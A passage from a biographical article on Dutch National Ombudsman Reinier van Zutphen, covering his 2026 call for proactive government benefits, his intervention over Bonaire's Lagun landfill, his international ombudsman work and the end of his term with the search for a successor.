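A paper form helps people who cannot use a website, but they still have to know that a benefit exists. Van Zutphen therefore wants the government to be proactive and use information it already holds to help people before they ask. He set out this position in May 2026 in another ombudsman vision, *Ombudsvisie Proactieve overheid*.

He had strong figures to support his position. About 679,000 people do not receive the healthcare allowance they are entitled to, and 196,000 households do not receive the rent allowance. Including an allowance for families, more than a billion euros went unclaimed in 2021. Some people do not know about the money or are ashamed to ask for it. Others reasonably fear having to pay it back, because 2.3 million of the 8 million allowances awarded each year turn out to be too high.

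Van Zutphen wants the government to grant benefits automatically where it can, especially those that place no obligations on the recipient. For benefits that carry obligations, such as looking for work or reporting changes, it should offer people an application prefilled with the details it already has. Once it has granted a benefit, it should not take the money back, a principle he calls "granted is granted".

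Experience so far suggests that giving applicants less to do helps. When the government wrote to more than 200,000 people who might be entitled to the healthcare allowance, about 35 per cent applied. The student finance agency ticked the box for a supplementary grant by default, then checked who was entitled to it. Applications rose from 73 to 93 per cent in vocational education and from 69 to 90 per cent in higher education. The results are not directly comparable, partly because some people who received the letter may not have been entitled to the allowance.

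Van Zutphen also set conditions for using the data. It must be accurate, and agencies must correct errors everywhere, not only in their own files. They may use the data to help people but not for enforcement. People must be able to refuse a benefit and change their minds later. But he complained that officials too often use privacy law as a reason not to do the right thing.

Van Zutphen sees proactive public service as a duty. His general rule is "the more proactive, the better", and in the European Network of Ombudsmen's *Ombudsman* (2026) he says that proactive services "should not be optional" and must become the norm. *Visie proactieve dienstverlening* (2026), from Gebruiker Centraal, a network that promotes user-friendly public services, is more cautious and treats proactive service as a means to be used only where it adds value for people.

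### When no official decides

This seems to contradict what he wrote in 2021, because a computer that grants a benefit without anyone looking at the case has replaced the official who used to decide. Van Zutphen does not discuss this apparent contradiction in the 2026 vision, which mentions neither the earlier report nor the stop button.

One could reconcile the two positions by treating decisions in someone's favour differently from decisions against them. Van Zutphen does not make this distinction himself; he separates benefits with obligations from benefits without them. But the 2021 report contains the beginnings of it. One of its examples is a system that checks whether people qualify for more time to pay. It immediately approves requests from those who qualify and refers the rest to an official. The footnote about impact also lends some support to the distinction, because a mistaken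 approval usually does less harm than a mistaken refusal.

"Granted is granted" makes this solution more convincing. Under the present system an allowance can turn into a debt a year later, so granting one automatically may lead to a decision against the recipient. That danger largely disappears if the state bears the cost of its own mistakes. It is less clear what should happen when the mistake is not the state's. The owner of the cars had given false details, and Van Zutphen does not say whether someone who did the same to get a benefit could keep the money.

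The distinction does not work well in two cases. The first is when the system overlooks someone. A person with a wrong address or income on file may receive nothing. No official has refused the benefit, so there is no letter to object to, and people used to automatic payments may not think to apply. Van Zutphen does want the government to show people what else they might be entitled to, which would help those who look.

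The second is a payment that causes a loss elsewhere. Van Zutphen points out that a higher benefit can make people lose their allowances or help from the municipality, and that compensation for a government mistake can lead to a higher tax bill. The right to refuse a benefit helps here only if people can see the whole effect beforehand, which they now find very difficult.

Proactive government also depends on agencies sharing data, as they did in the car case. Allowing agencies to use the data only to help people would remove some of the danger, but records that show who is entitled to a benefit also show who is not, and a government looking for fraud will be tempted to use them.

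The rule from 2021 could be kept in a narrower form. A computer could grant a benefit by itself, but an official would have to make any decision to refuse, reduce or end one. People the computer misses would still need a stop button, or at least someone to call who can look beyond the system.

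## Work in the Caribbean and abroad, and the end of his term

The Caribbean islands of Bonaire, Sint Eustatius and Saba have been special municipalities of the Netherlands since 2010. Together they form the Caribbean Netherlands, which falls within the National Ombudsman's remit. Aruba, Curaçao and Sint Maarten are separate countries within the Kingdom of the Netherlands and have their own ombudsmen.

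Islanders can take complaints about their island government directly to the ombudsman, while people in the European part of the country must first complain to the public body itself. His staff visit the islands two or three times a year and hold sessions where people can explain a problem in person. In 2025 the office received 139 questions and complaints from the islands, down from 247 the year before. It attributes the drop partly to holding fewer sessions there.

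Of the 139 complaints, 49 were about the government of Bonaire. Van Zutphen also investigated nine older complaints about its planning department. Seven people had applied for land to lease and two had asked for road maintenance, and none of them could find out what was happening with their request. Some got no answer, and others got wrong or contradictory information. Van Zutphen acknowledged that the island was short of staff and its population was growing fast, but did not accept this as an excuse. He wanted the island government to confirm every request, give a date for its decision and tell people if it would miss that date.

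Another resident complained about people illegally digging up diabase, a rock used for roads and houses, around her home. Others then dumped rubbish in the holes. The island's enforcement department told her it could do nothing about the dumping until there was a policy on diabase. On 10 September 2025 Van Zutphen visited the site with the island's most senior official and was shocked by the amount of waste. In December he ruled that the department should have worked out with others what it could do, and recommended that the island government make a concrete proposal about her claim for damages.

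### The landfill at Lagun

The day after that visit he went to Bonaire's landfill at Lagun, where he talked to nearby residents and the directors of Selibon, which processes the island's waste. He said he had been speechless and called the situation "an assault on public health", according to BES-Reporter's *Ombudsman on Bonaire*.

On 29 September he wrote to the House committee for relations within the Kingdom, describing a site that was operating without a permit and repeatedly caught fire (Nationale ombudsman, 2025). Harmful substances had turned up in the air, the soil and the sea. The Human Environment and Transport Inspectorate (ILT) had called the situation urgent and worrying, and the national public health institute, RIVM, and Wageningen University had confirmed risks to health and the environment. Families reported health problems. Parents said their children could not play outside,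 and people were spending extra money to stay safely indoors.

The two-page letter contains no measurements. Van Zutphen did not estimate how many people the landfill had made ill or link it to a particular disease. His evidence showed that people were at risk, but they still did not know what the smoke had done to them, and he wanted the government to help them find out.

He demanded that the dumping stop immediately. He also called for a recovery operation to give current and former neighbours of the site recognition, a clear picture of their health and a place where their children could grow up safely. He appealed mainly to equality, arguing that what would be unthinkable in the European Netherlands must not be normal in the Caribbean part.

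In the same letter, Van Zutphen warned that Selibon lacked the equipment and money to do its job responsibly, and that everyone on Bonaire would face a health risk if the company had to stop work. The weak point of his demand is that he did not explain where the island's rubbish should go once Lagun was closed. Closing the landfill before there is an alternative could create much the same danger in more places.

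The House reacted within a day. On 30 September, members Bruyning and White (2025) cited the ombudsman in *Motie van de leden Bruyning en White* and asked the government to close the landfill as soon as possible and arrange a recovery operation. The House adopted the motion, although "as soon as possible" gave the government more leeway than Van Zutphen had given it.

In November the state secretary for Kingdom relations, Eddie van Marum, signed an agreement with Bonaire's executive council to close the landfill by the end of 2028 instead of 2030. The ministry would help with the most urgent risks, according to Rijksdienst Caribisch Nederland's *Selibon Lagun landfill to close by end of 2028*. The council promised 3.8 million dollars for 2025 and 2.3 million for 2026 to stabilize Selibon. In his letter to the House (Tweede Kamer), Van Marum wrote that the talks had started with the inspectorate's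 findings and his earlier visit to the island. But he signed the agreement partly to carry out the House's motion, so Van Zutphen probably had some influence on it through the House.

Van Zutphen wrote to the committee again on 10 February 2026, two days before a debate. This time he argued that the Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management could no longer stay uninvolved. In March, Ceder asked the cabinet in *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Ceder c.s* (2026) to respond to all of the ombudsman's recommendations within two weeks and to adopt them as far as it could.

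The answer came ten weeks later, in the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2026), dated 26 May. State secretary Bertram agreed that the landfill threatened the environment and public health but rejected an immediate stop, because the island first had to improve how it managed and processed its waste. On 30 April Bertram had decided that Bonaire could build a new dumping area on the existing site without an environmental impact assessment, to bridge the time until 2028. New trucks and a waste press were on order, more material was available to cover the waste, and the site was being monitored more closely for fires.

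Van Zutphen got more of what he wanted on the ministry's role. Bertram planned to make the ministry responsible for waste companies' permits, so that the inspectorate could supervise the companies directly and intervene before problems occurred. Changing the rules would take at least six months. Bonaire's island council had asked for help and supported the change, which made it easier for the national government to take over a local task.

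Bertram did not commit to a recovery operation for the people who had lived in the smoke for years, and only wanted to discuss one with the executive council soon. The ministry would set up a network to measure pollution around the site, and another state secretary had promised to discuss a relocation plan for residents with the council.

In June, RIVM (2026) advised on further research but stressed that the authorities already knew enough to take useful measures. It said that research would lose its value if it delayed those measures. This supports Van Zutphen's view that the matter was urgent, but it does not show whether dumping could have stopped at once.

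According to BES-Reporter's *Central government takes control of Lagun landfill*, the ministry, the island government and the inspectorate later signed a declaration of cooperation so they could start before the new rules took effect. The consultancy KPMG found that it was still largely unclear how Bonaire would process its waste after 2028, BES-Reporter reported in *Bonaire Landfill Must Close in 2028, but No Alternative Yet in Place*. Van Zutphen had left the same question open in his letters of September 2025, but answering it was the government's responsibility.

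### Ombudsmen abroad

In April 2015, less than a month after taking office, Van Zutphen went to Warsaw for a conference with the European Ombudsman and colleagues from several countries. They met in the newly opened museum of Jewish history. Marian Turski, a survivor of Auschwitz, told them that the worst thing about the camp was that the authorities saw prisoners as insects. He said that people today need empathy and compassion from one another.

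The day after his return, Van Zutphen told Doornbos that he had tried to practise this all those years, as a judge and in the rest of his life. The conference also confirmed that his colleagues elsewhere in Europe, like him, heard mostly from people who could write a good letter, and received no complaints on some subjects where they knew there were problems. This supported his plan to go out and look for complaints.

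National and regional ombudsman offices exchange information through the European Network of Ombudsmen. It is coordinated by the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about European Union institutions. The network has published news from Van Zutphen's office, including his call for proactive government. Judging by the list of his positions in the annual report for 2025, he holds no post in the network.

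Van Zutphen holds two unpaid posts in the International Ombudsman Institute (IOI), a worldwide association whose members share knowledge and support ombudsmen in difficulty. He has been on its World Board since 4 April 2022 and president of its European region since 13 May 2024. His office is a voting member, according to IOI's *National Ombudsman of the Netherlands*. It hosted the institute's world conference in The Hague in 2024.

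As regional president he organised a workshop in February 2025 on the new European pact on asylum and migration, which takes effect in 2026 and may create new work for ombudsmen. In January 2025 his staff trained European colleagues in dealing with people who keep complaining or become abusive.

He also wants ombudsmen to make more use of the Venice Principles, a set of international standards for their work. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, drew them up in 2019, and the United Nations General Assembly has referred to them in three resolutions. Not everyone finds them clear, so Van Zutphen is trying to get the commission to help explain them. Ombudsmen whose governments ignore them could then point to an authoritative text on how governments should treat their office. The explanation could also help in the Netherlands, where Van Zutphen's own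 remit is under review.

Much of his other work abroad is regular contact with individual offices. In 2025 he discussed the migration pact with the Greek ombudsman in Athens and received a delegation from Indonesia, which wanted to know how an office copes with extra tasks. A joint project with the Serbian ombudsman ended with a conference in Belgrade, and the two offices plan a help desk where Serbian staff can consult Dutch colleagues. At a meeting in Brussels in September, ombudsmen from Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg discussed a right to make mistakes, which would let people correct a form without the government treating them as fraudsters. He has argued for something similar in the Netherlands since he took office.

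Van Zutphen is also the Veterans Ombudsman. In that role, he and his Norwegian colleague visited Dutch soldiers in Lithuania in 2025 to see how their situation had changed since 2023. He reported his findings to the House and the Ministry of Defence. He also spoke at a conference of military ombudsmen in Johannesburg about veterans and families who get stuck in complicated systems.

The National Ombudsman says this work benefits people in the Netherlands. The benefit is hard to measure because most of the examples in the annual report are meetings and agreements to keep working together. The best evidence comes from the Caribbean. After the ombudsman of Curaçao and Amnesty International raised concerns about migrants without residence permits on Curaçao, Van Zutphen's staff visited Bonaire several times to see how such migrants lived there.

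They found that the island needed more workers than it had, especially in construction and catering, and that migrants without permits filled part of the gap. Some worked long hours for little or no pay and paid far too much rent. Migrants received necessary medical care but often could not pay for it. Government policy focused mostly on preventing illegal residence. On 16 December 2025 Van Zutphen asked the home affairs minister to give migrants a chance to legalise their stay if they did work that islanders could not do, and to protect people living in inhumane conditions. The minister had not replied by the time of the annual report.

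In November 2025, the four ombudsmen in the Kingdom put their cooperation in writing in The Hague, after meeting every year for a decade. The subjects they discussed included waste processing in the Caribbean.

### A request to stay on

On 15 June 2026, Van Zutphen (2026) wrote to the Speaker of the House to ask whether members would consider reappointing him from 1 April 2027. He wrote that he and more than two hundred colleagues had worked hard to restore people's trust in government, and that his larger investigations had led to changes. He mentioned his reports on recovery after the Groningen earthquakes, the Limburg floods and the childcare benefits scandal, and his continuing attention to poverty and Q fever. About the years ahead, he wrote only that there was still much to gain for citizens and government.

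He reminded the Speaker that the law allows a short procedure for a sitting ombudsman, which the House had used in 2020, and offered to answer questions. He was 66 that summer, and an ombudsman has to leave at 70, so a third term would have lasted about three years instead of the full six.

The home affairs committee put the letter on the agenda for the closed part of its meeting on 18 June, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Procedurevergadering Binnenlandse Zaken* (2026). The letter came up again in closed session on 2 July, when members also received a staff note on the procedure for appointing or reappointing an ombudsman. The Tweede Kamer's *Besluitenlijst van de procedurevergadering van donderdag 2 juli 2026* (2026) records the outcome only as "Besproken" (discussed).

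News came the next day that he would leave when his term ended and that the House would look for a successor. In a statement published by the European Network of Ombudsmen, Van Zutphen said he could easily have continued for several more years with just as much energy, but he thought the end of his second term "makes sense as a time to start looking for a successor". He promised that until he left, he would keep working for people who need a proactive government.

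Neither the House nor Van Zutphen has publicly explained what happened between the letter and the announcement. *Van Zutphen stopt als Nationale ombudsman* (2026), a news agency report in De Dagelijkse Standaard, gives no reason either. There is no public record that the House refused his request or that he withdrew it.

### The search for a successor

The House advertised the post in the autumn, with a salary of 15,158 euros a month and an application deadline of 22 October 2026, according to Binnenlands Bestuur's *Nationale Ombudsman*. The new ombudsman will also be Veterans Ombudsman and be responsible for the Caribbean Netherlands.

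As in 2014, three senior office-holders first draw up a shortlist. According to the Tweede Kamer's description of the procedure, they normally do not rank the candidates, and the House does not publish the list. Outsiders therefore usually learn a name only when the House is almost ready to vote.

By early December 2026 the House had not announced a nominee. When it chose Van Zutphen, it did not vote until February, so the search is not necessarily late. Van Zutphen has not announced what he will do after 1 April 2027.
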